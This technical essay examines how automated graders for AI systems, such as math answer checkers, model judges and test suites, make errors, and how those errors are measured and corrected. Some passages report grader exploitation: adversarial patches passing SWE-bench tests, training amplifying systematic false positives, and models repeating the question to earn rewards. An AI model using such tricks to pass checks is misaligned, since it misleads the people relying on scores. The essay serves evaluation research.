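# Testing the robustness of automated graders and verifiers

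## What automated graders do and how their errors are counted

An automated grader is a program or a model that decides whether an AI system's submission passes. The submission may be an answer to a mathematics problem, a computer program, or a software agent's changes to a database. Developers average the grader's verdicts over a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, to get a score for comparing systems. They also use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of training models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Papers on training usually call the grader a verifier.

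Benchmarks and training both treat the grader's verdict as true. If the grader rejects correct work, the benchmark score is too low and training discourages that work. If it accepts wrong work, the score is too high and training reinforces the mistake.

### Four kinds of grader, and the stages of a verdict

An answer checker uses rules to find the final answer in a text and compare it with a reference answer. A model judge is a language model that grades a text, with or without a reference answer. It might read a support conversation and decide whether the agent explained a refund clearly. A test suite is a set of executable tests that a submitted program has to pass. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. A state check examines the files, database or machine that an agent leaves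 behind. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

In all four kinds a verdict passes through roughly the same stages. The grader extracts the part of the submission that counts, normalises it into a standard form, compares it with a reference or executes it, and decides. Any stage can fail. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how this happened on a public ranking of open models. The old answer checker expected every answer inside one set sentence, so when a model wrote the correct 7/9 in a sentence of its own, the checker extracted nothing and marked the answer wrong. Where extraction worked, normalisation could fail: the checker could not turn "100%" or a union of two intervals into an algebraic expression.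 And where both worked, the comparison treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. (Whether they ought to count as equal is a decision that somebody has to make.)

A test suite extracts the program from the reply and runs it, and a state check compares the relevant records with the expected ones. A model judge does most of the grading in a single reading, but a program must still turn the judge's reply into a yes or a no. That step can be very reliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) records 19 unparseable judgments out of 413,581 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The reference can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error in RLVR, reports wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems.

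### False positives, false negatives and coverage

A false positive is a wrong submission that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct submission that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of wrong submissions. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the number of false negatives divided by the number of correct submissions. Statisticians often use the complements, sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR).

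The denominators are easy to mix up. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. That percentage is a share of the rejections, so calculating the FNR also requires knowing how many correct answers the grader accepted. The FNR is undefined when a set has no correct submissions. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran graders on some sets like this and reports the FNR there as not applicable instead of as zero.

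A grader's designer chooses what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer of a mathematics reward wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the grader returns any verdict instead of crashing or timing out. It is counted separately because, as Xin (2026) explains in *Where the Verifier Fails*, a grader that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them, so its FPR is 0% even though it has judged none of them. Ray encountered this with jsonschema, a validator that checks whether structured data has the required form. It accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but its coverage was also zero because it failed to parse any of them. Benchmarks usually score a crash as a failure, so a crash on a correct submission counts towards the FNR in the calculations below.

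### From error rates to an observed pass rate

Suppose a system truly solves a share p of its tasks. The grader accepts the correct submissions at the rate 1 − FNR, which adds p(1 − FNR) to the pass rate, and the wrong ones at the rate FPR, which adds (1 − p)FPR. The observed pass rate q is the sum:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

A grader with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10% overstates the score of a weak system and understates that of a strong one. For a weak system with p = 10%, correct submissions add 9 points to the measured pass rate and wrong ones add 4.5, so q = 13.5% and a third of the passes are false. For a strong system with p = 90%, they add 81 points and 0.5, so q = 81.5% and fewer than one pass in a hundred is false. The true gap of 80 points between the systems is therefore measured as 68. The two errors cancel where p = FPR/(FPR + FNR), which is one third for this grader.

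Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards:

p = (q − FPR)/(1 − FPR − FNR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.85 in the example. J also appears in corrections of training rewards.

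The inversion is impossible at J = 0, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the judge does better than random guessing. A small positive J still magnifies errors, so with J = 0.1, an error of two points in q becomes an error of twenty points in p. Uncertainty about the error rates can also make the corrected rates unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The specificity for one catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that reported no positives in the main batch, so reweighting its positives could not recover the true number.

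The inversion also fails when people assume one pair of error rates for every system. Suppose two systems each solve half their tasks and the grader has an FPR of 5% for both, but it rejects 10% of the first system's correct answers and 30% of the second's, because the second uses an unusual notation. Their scores are 47.5% and 37.5%. Something similar happened on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When Hugging Face replaced its answer checker and graded 3,751 models again, the average score rose by 4.66 points, while the scores of Qwen models more than doubled and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models typically put their answers in a LaTeX box, and the old checker could not extract answers in that format.

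Correcting a grader's results with the wrong error rates can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two model judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than in Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53), and their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Applying the inversion with the same error rates for both models widened that false deficit to 33 points under one judge and 22 under the other, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Another estimator, which relies on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but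 overstated its lead about threefold. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before trusting any corrected comparison, and weakening the claim when J is low.

### Where the true verdicts come from

Measuring FPR and FNR requires knowing which submissions are correct. The four ways to find this out differ in what they can establish.

The most direct way to measure a grader's errors is for people to read a sample of submissions alongside its verdicts. A random sample gives the rates of both wrong passes and wrong failures on the system's real outputs, and it also turns up problems nobody was looking for. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then noticed that the checker rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and also found ambiguous instructions and irreproducible tasks. After the repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the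 software that lets the model act), the score was 95%. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the rise came from fixing the grader. Human audits are also slow, and a few hundred readings are too few to measure an error that happens once in a thousand submissions. Auditors can make mistakes too. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards it.

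A metamorphic test checks a grader without needing a labeller. The tester changes a submission in a way that cannot affect its correctness, such as adding a full stop after a correct answer, or in a way that must make it wrong, and then checks the grader's verdict. Xin used this method to obtain more than 300,000 verdicts from mathematics checkers. If a checker rejects an equivalent answer, that is certainly a false negative, provided that the checker's declared rules cover that form of answer. The method does not measure how often a benchmark rejects correct answers, because real models do not produce the rewrites in the proportions that the tester chose. It also misses kinds of error that nobody thought to test for.

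One can also run a stricter grader over the same submissions and look at the disagreements. For code, this usually means adding tests. The method takes little effort and works on real outputs, but the stricter grader is only a proxy for correctness. Gupta and Joshi report a case on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, where inspection showed that only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong programs. The comparison also misses any error that both graders share. And a grader may seem strict partly because it fails to parse some inputs. When Ray replaced one open-source mathematics checker with a stricter one, the false positives fell from 10 in 60 to none, but coverage fell from 90% to 76%, so 24 of the stricter checker's 60 rejections were parsing failures.

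Adversarial search means trying to get a grader to accept wrong work. One success proves that a false positive exists and shows what it looks like, but a search that finds nothing may just have been too short. The success rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an attacker got a known-incorrect patch past the tests for 18.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. These figures are shares of tasks rather than of wrong submissions, so they are not false positive rates.

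### Three pressures on a grader

A grader's error rate depends on which submissions it grades, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* computes both error rates separately for each pair of answering model and judge.

Ordinary variation puts the least pressure on a grader. Honest attempts differ in notation, length and layout, and the grader misgrades some, but nobody has selected them for having passed, so the pass-rate formula applies directly. The error rates still change with the models being graded. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that wrongly accepted 32% of incorrect responses from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones.

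Grader errors do more damage under selection, where a system makes many attempts and keeps one that passes. Even if the system does not try to fool the grader, selection keeps wrong answers that pass as well as correct ones. Suppose that a system cannot solve a task and that the grader accepts each wrong attempt with a probability of 5%, independently. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If the system instead solves the task one time in ten and the FNR is again 10%, the first accepted attempt is wrong a third of the time, and allowing more attempts does not lower that share.

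*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, warned that software tests make both kinds of error. To measure the effect, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original tests as the filter and a much larger set of tests as the truth. They found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that false passes made up a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs. The pass-rate formula predicts some of this difference for any fixed grader, as with the weak and strong systems above.

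Exploitation occurs when a person or a training process steers towards submissions that pass because of the grader's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether the response is correct, from systematic ones, which depend on some other property, such as a keyword. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model under training can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If one form of wrong answer always passes but makes up only one in a thousand honest wrong answers, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate in an audit. After training has reinforced it, it could be most of what the model writes. Ray's experiments with deliberately faulty graders show how quickly such errors can become common. In 51% of fresh mathematics cases, the faulty grader accepted an answer that a stricter one rejected. After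 one round of keeping those cases and mutating them, the figure was 100%. The same happened with tool calls and code.

### What a clean result is worth

Testers sometimes report that a grader made no errors at all. If the true error rate is u, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − u)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

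For large n this is close to 3/n, so 300 clean trials put the error rate below about 1%. For small n the approximation is poor, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% after three clean trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the bound for small drug trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. In one study, Ray's strict code grader rejected all 16 wrong programs and accepted all 4 correct ones. By the formula, those counts are compatible with an FPR of up to 17% and an FNR of up to 53%.

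The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the submissions one cares about. Three hundred rewrites of the same answer are far from independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a count is zero, and the same question applies to graders. If a grader rejects all 300 honest wrong answers in a test, its FPR on honest answers is probably below 1%, but an attacker may still get a wrong answer accepted on the first try.

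## Answer checkers under changes of format

An answer checker for mathematics has to handle many ways of writing the same number. If the reference answer is 32/11, a model might write 64/22, 2.909, "x = 32/11", or a fraction in LaTeX (the typesetting language that most models use for formulas) followed by a full stop. A person would readily accept most of these, but a checker accepts only those its rules can match to the reference. A rule that lets it accept more correct answers can also make it accept wrong ones.

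### One answer, stage by stage

*Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models from worked solutions, describes a typical recent checker. It looks for the last expression in a LaTeX box or, if there is no box, for the phrase "the final answer is". A reply that ends "so x = 32/11", with neither, fails at this step even if the mathematics is correct. The paper deliberately avoids falling back on the last number in the reply, because a number in the reasoning may happen to match the reference answer. With that fallback, if the reference answer were 12, a reply that broke off after "there are 12 months in a year" would pass.

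A single extraction bug can make a checker both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the open-source checker behind the regraded leaderboard, used to merge answers from separate boxes. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, if a reply boxed 1 and then revised its answer to a boxed 2, the checker extracted the set {1, 2}. It would therefore mark the final answer of 2 wrong when the reference was 2 and right when the reference was {1, 2}. A release in February 2025 fixed the bug.

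The checker then normalises the answer by removing spaces, units, currency signs and other decoration. If it fails to remove even a full stop, it may reject a correct answer, but removing too much can make it accept a wrong one. Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10, which helps when the reference omits the unit, but it presumably reduces "10 km" to 10 as well. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a reference answer can also alter the expression, so Skywork's reward function first compares the parsed submission with the original reference and calls Math-Verify's comparison only if that fails.

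Checkers differ in how large a difference they allow between two numbers. The checker in *Entropy Regularization* allows one millionth, so it rejects 2.909 for 32/11, which is 2.90909… The instructions for a model judge in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) count this same pair as a match because the two numbers agree to two decimal places. Either policy is defensible, but two-decimal rounding also accepts 2.913, so a faulty derivation can pass if its answer is that close.

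In the last, symbolic stage, the checker converts both expressions to algebra, usually with the Python library SymPy, subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero. *Entropy Regularization* limits each attempt to five seconds because some model outputs take very long to simplify. This stage also rejects some correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that SymPy failed to match −4in with −4ni when the reference also set the imaginary unit in upright type. SymPy also failed to match two copies of a probability density with their factors in different orders.

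A wrong answer can pass the symbolic stage if it is equivalent to the reference but doesn't answer the question. A model asked to solve 2x + 1 < 5, for example, could copy out the inequality, which is equivalent to x < 2. Math-Verify therefore rejects any inequality when the reference is an interval, so that a model in training cannot earn rewards by repeating the question. This rule also rejects a properly solved "x < 2" when the reference is (−∞, 2). As a benchmark grader, the library repairs malformed LaTeX such as "frac13", which it reads as 1/3. Hugging Face recommends turning this repair off when the library provides training rewards, so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX, even though this means rejecting some correct answers.

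### Xin's audit of four checkers

According to Hugging Face's guide to evaluation, as reported by Xin, a grader using SymPy accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared them with themselves. A model that reproduced every reference word for word would therefore score about 94%. The guide attributed these failures to LaTeX parsing, and in a September 2026 audit, Xin set out to find which forms of answer were responsible.

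Xin collected 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and Big-Math (a large training collection). Xin then applied 43 transformations in 14 categories to these answers. Some preserve the meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction in a different LaTeX style. Others change it, such as adding one to the answer. For a third group, which includes putting the answer in a box or adding a unit, whether a checker should accept the changed answer depends on what its designer promised to handle, so Xin reported those results separately. Xin ran every check in its own process with a five-second limit to count crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

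The four checkers were Math-Verify in a mode that reads LaTeX, Math-Verify in a mode that reads plain expressions such as 1/2, a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, and a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then SymPy. Together they gave 307,420 verdicts. The table covers the transformations that preserve meaning, so the right verdict is always to accept.

| Checker | Variants Xin counted | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted out of all 31,266 variants |
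|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain mode | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

Xin reports a range of 53.8% to 95.2% "on identical inputs", but the inputs differed because Xin left out the categories that each checker does not claim to handle. The last column includes them, using the rejection rates Xin publishes for the omitted categories. The range then falls to about 42% to 87%, and the string normaliser loses its lead because it rejected every set and every unreduced fraction, which its original score left out. Omitting these categories is fair when testing a program for bugs, but they matter to someone choosing a grader, because the checker rejects correct answers whether or not it claims to handle them.

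The coverage column shows that all the cascade's failures were crashes or timeouts. It returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions or the 634 sets, and accepted every equivalent answer that it did judge. A program that accepted everything would do the same, because the test contained only correct answers. Xin concludes that the cascade and the string normaliser fail for opposite reasons, but the two disagreed on only 0.4% of the answers that both judged. Together with the totals, this implies that the normaliser rejected practically every answer on which the cascade crashed. A benchmark that scores a crash as a failure would therefore give nearly the same results with either checker, at least on correct answers. The difference still matters for repair, because a developer can log a crash and send the answer to another checker, whereas a wrongly rejected answer looks the same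 as a wrong one.

Xin's most practical finding is that changes to whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX mode and 74.1% of those of its plain mode. Xin therefore argues that the problem is careless string handling, which is mostly easy to fix, rather than difficult grammar. This is partly right, since the LaTeX mode rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation variants and about 3% of all the others together. But it also rejected 37.5% of the variants in set notation. These account for only 3.8% of the failures because Xin tested 634 of them, compared with 15,704 variants with changed whitespace or punctuation. The 93% figure would be lower on a benchmark whose answers were mostly sets.

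The two Math-Verify modes disagreed on 49.9% of the variants. For this comparison, Xin gave both modes the same inputs, including forms that the plain mode is not meant to read. Based on the published rejection rates, those forms account for at least 46% of the disagreements. On the forms that both modes should handle, the modes disagreed on at most 37% of the variants, which is still a lot for two settings of one library.

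### How a tolerance lets wrong answers in

The cascade's numeric stage has a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. It accepts a submission a for a reference b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|

The checker's tolerance grows with the reference answer, so it accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is at least 10,000. It rejects 10,000 for a reference of 9,999 but accepts 10,001 for a reference of 10,000. For a reference of one million, it would accept an error of 100.

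Xin's results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 whose reference was smaller. The other three checkers accepted none at any size. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on this test was 16.0% because that share of the references were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on a competition whose answers all lie between 0 and 999, but on counting problems with answers in the millions, the checker would accept a close estimate as correct.

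An absolute tolerance causes errors on small numbers instead of large ones. If a checker allows a difference of one millionth and the right answer is a probability of 3 in 10 million, it accepts zero. A designer can avoid both problems by requiring exact equality when the reference answer is an integer or a fraction, and using a tolerance only when the reference answer is rounded.

### How far to trust the audit

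One independent researcher carried out the audit. Its metamorphic tests need no human labels, but deciding what each checker is supposed to handle takes judgement, as Xin acknowledges, and the table shows how much that decision can change a score.

The synthetic answers affect the results more than the paper suggests. Xin added them because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, the acceptance rate is 57.5% for the plain mode, 84.1% for the LaTeX mode, 87.8% for the string normaliser and 88.3% for the cascade. The cascade overtakes the normaliser, whose score falls by more than seven points, although Xin says the ordering is preserved. Xin does not explain the fall. The gap between the best and worst scores narrows from 41 points to 31.

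My biggest doubt would be about delimiters, if one had to pick a single weakness to recheck.

Math-Verify extracts LaTeX only from inside a mathematical environment, so it finds nothing in a bare expression, and an expression between single dollar signs has to fit on one line. The paper does not state how Xin wrapped the answers, but they were probably wrapped somehow, since the LaTeX mode accepted 79.9% of them. If Xin put each variant between single dollar signs, an answer with a newline at the end would fail because of the documented one-line limit. Models more often put the line break, like the full stop, after the closing dollar sign. Another project's code, CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, trims the whitespace from the answer and then adds double dollar signs if the answer has no delimiters. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* lists this step as off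 by default, so it is easy to miss. Until somebody reruns the audit with trimmed and properly wrapped answers, the 93% figure is weak evidence about the library in normal use.

Xin describes the LaTeX mode as the library's default, but Hugging Face's documentation says the default is both modes together and recommends this for model outputs. Xin tested each mode alone, so neither 79.9% nor 53.8% was measured with the documented default. Both figures are also limited to version 0.9.0. *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Kydlíček, 2025) lists 17 versions in the year to January 2026, and Skywork noticed changes in the library's behaviour between the versions it tried.

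Despite these doubts, Xin's recommendation that papers report the checker, its version and its settings is sensible. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library has a reward function for MATH that uses Math-Verify if the user has installed it and otherwise compares strings after trimming whitespace. Two teams could therefore run the same training code with different graders without knowing it.

### Wrong rejections in real model outputs

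*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker on real model outputs, whereas Xin did not weight the variants by how often models write them. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered each problem in a version of Big-Math four times, and Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software, graded the replies. The checker rejected 226,000 replies that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed these, and Xu and colleagues counted the 87,000 (38.5%) that both judged correct as false negatives.

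Gupta and Joshi cite this audit of rejected answers. The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly describes the result as over 38% of "model-generated responses", when it is a share of the rejected answers only. The dataset has over 250,000 problems, so four replies to each make at least a million, and the 87,000 correct replies that the checker rejected are less than 9% of that total. If the checker accepted nearly all the remaining replies and they were nearly all correct, its false-negative rate was around 10%.

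The count looks sound. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the supposed false negatives and found one mistake. They did not sample the replies that the two models left as wrong, so some correct answers may be missing from the count.

The share of a checker's rejections that are mistakes depends heavily on how often the model answers correctly. For example, a checker might reject 10% of correct answers and never accept a wrong one. If a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, the checker rejects 9 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If a model gets only 10 right, the same checker rejects 1 correct answer and 90 wrong ones, so about 1% of its rejections are mistakes.

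Xin's figures have a different denominator, the number of correct answers tested, and the tester chose those answers. The audit does not establish a lower bound on the reported rates of about 38%, although Xin suggests that it does because it covers only changes of format. The plain mode's 46.2% rejection rate is already above 38%, and a set of real outputs with few awkward formats could produce far fewer rejections than either audit.

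In the *TinyV* data, the most common cause of checker errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting differences, such as missing spaces or different delimiters, and then notation differences, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact order may not be reliable. Trimming whitespace would still leave many of these errors, because no simple rule can match a sentence to a formula.

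### Rechecking rejections with a small model

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether a rejected answer was in fact correct. They used 159,000 training examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones. During reinforcement learning, Prime Verifier grades every answer first, and the small model then checks only the rejected ones. Adding this second check increased the resources needed for training by 6%.

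Xu and colleagues compared training with and without the recheck on two 7-billion-parameter models, using four benchmarks. The three standard ones were MATH, AMC (an American school competition) and a set of olympiad problems. The fourth, HardVerify-Math, consists of 250 problems they chose because the answers are hard to check.

| Model and benchmark | Prime Verifier alone | With the recheck |
|---|---|---|
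| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, olympiad problems | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The gains of 10 and 6 points on HardVerify-Math are substantial. Elsewhere the differences are small, and two are negative. The five-point gain on AMC probably amounts to four questions, since the percentages fit a set of 83. Xu and colleagues also trained on problems where Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, so the recheck had more errors to correct than it would on an ordinary mixture of problems. But they used Prime Verifier to grade answers on the three standard benchmarks. If the recheck taught a model to write correct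 answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects, those scores understate the gain.

A recheck of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false-negative rate and can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, and the second grader then rejects 10% of the rejected answers that are correct and accepts 5% of those that are wrong. Together they reject only 1% of correct answers but accept about 6% of wrong ones. For a model that solves 10% of its problems, the measured pass rate rises from 9.9% to 15.3%. The recheck helps most with strong models, whose rejected answers are often correct. The same arithmetic applies to the code-model training described in *CWM* (2025), which accepted an answer if either Math-Verify or a second rule-based checker did.

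A language model can also both extract and compare answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for this and reports nearly the same results as human graders. It argues that allowing only answers that are numbers or SymPy objects, as the benchmark FrontierMath does, limits the questions a benchmark can include. Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this restriction may also hurt training. When they trained the same two models on problems with easily checked answers, the models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below the scores in both columns of the table. But a grader that reads language can also be influenced by it. Xin cites a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which rule-based checkers failed through brittle parsing and model judges failed through reward hacking.

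## Model judges under changes of length and presentation

A model judge can recognize that 64/22 equals 32/11 without a special rule, because it processes the whole reply. But the reply's length, layout or tone can also change the verdict, even when the content stays the same.

The size of the effect depends on what the judge has to decide. A judge that picks the better of two answers has no fixed standard, so when the answers are about equally good, a tidier layout may determine which one it picks. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) observed this directly in typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing a verdict. In most of their tests, an irrelevant change to the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

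A judge with a reference answer only has to check whether the solution's final answer matches it. Redundant sentences elsewhere in the solution don't change whether the answers match, so presentation should affect the verdict only if the judge overlooks the final answer or loses track of its task. However, judges of this kind do accept some content-free replies.

### Changing one feature and counting the flips

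A metamorphic test cleanly measures the effect of length or presentation on a judge by changing one surface feature and counting how often the verdict flips. Because judges do not always repeat their own verdicts, the tester also needs to send the unchanged prompt twice and subtract the flips that happen anyway. People have to confirm that the content stayed the same, since otherwise a flip may be the right response.

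Lukassen and colleagues used the first control. They built 13,251 altered prompts from pairs of answers in CALM, an existing benchmark of judge biases, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed 15% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but it also changed 9% when it received the same prompt again. The order of the answers therefore accounts for changes in about 6 of every 100 verdicts. The table gives this difference for two judges from 2024 and five from 2026.

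| Judge | Answers swapped | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 |

The order of the answers hardly affects the 2026 judges' verdicts. Padding still affects them, but it now counts against an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five newer judges chose the better answer less often once it was padded, despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard length. CALM pads only the worse answer, which a judge biased against padding would usually reject even without the padding. CALM's version of the test would therefore make the newer judges appear unaffected by length.

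The tone column combines rewrites of the better answer with rewrites of the worse one, and nearly all the flips come from the first group. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the newer judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. This probably overstates the bias, because the second control is missing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the rewrites, and Lukassen and colleagues added no human check. Both answers in each of these pairs reach the same correct result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite that scolds the reader may well be less clear. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's choice and others almost none, as you would expect if some rewrites had damaged the answer or if some pairs were hard to judge. These flip rates don't apply to a grader that has the reference answer, because it should accept both answers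 in every pair.

Raw flip rates, from which chance flips have not been subtracted, look worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for a very small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% for the much stronger MiniMax models. The bias rate for innocuous padding was 55% for the small judge and about 13% for MiniMax. The upper MiniMax figure for order is close to Qwen3.8-27B's 15% before subtraction, so chance may account for a good part of it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts a bias only where the original verdict was correct, which excludes ordinary misjudgments.

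### Longer answers may be better

A correlation between length and score does not prove bias. Suppose a model writes 100 long answers, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short answers, of which 50 are correct. A perfect grader passes 80% of the long answers and 50% of the short ones, so length predicts the score even though every verdict is right. Bias would appear as a difference in how the grader scores equally correct answers of different lengths, for instance if it rejected 5% of the correct long answers and 20% of the correct short ones.

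*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates the two explanations with two sets of pairs. In 25 pairs, one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges correctly preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. In another 50 pairs, the longer answer pads the shorter one without adding facts, so the right verdict is a tie. The bias score for these pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score amounts to a net six verdicts out of 50, so its apparent preference for shorter answers could be noise.

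These results seem to conflict with the 2026 judges' preference against padding, but the age of the models wasn't the only difference between the two experiments. Soumik's basic prompt was minimal, while the other experiment's prompt told the judges to ignore length. The experiments also used different instructions to produce the padding. These two studies therefore can't show whether newer models have a different preference from older ones.

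Markdown had a larger effect than length in Soumik's data. With the same content in markdown and in plain prose, the scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Readers might reasonably prefer headings and lists, so two people judged 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. With only 30 pairs, sampling error alone puts the human rate between about 40% and 75%, so the check is good evidence of bias in a judge that chose markdown 97% of the time but only weak evidence of bias in one that chose it 73% of the time.

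### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

When a benchmark already has thousands of verdicts, its maintainers can try to remove the effect of length afterwards. The best-known attempt is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions typical of chatbot users. A GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that a model's answer is better than a baseline model's, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Length easily changes this rate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by construction, but it scored 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

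Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction x:

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

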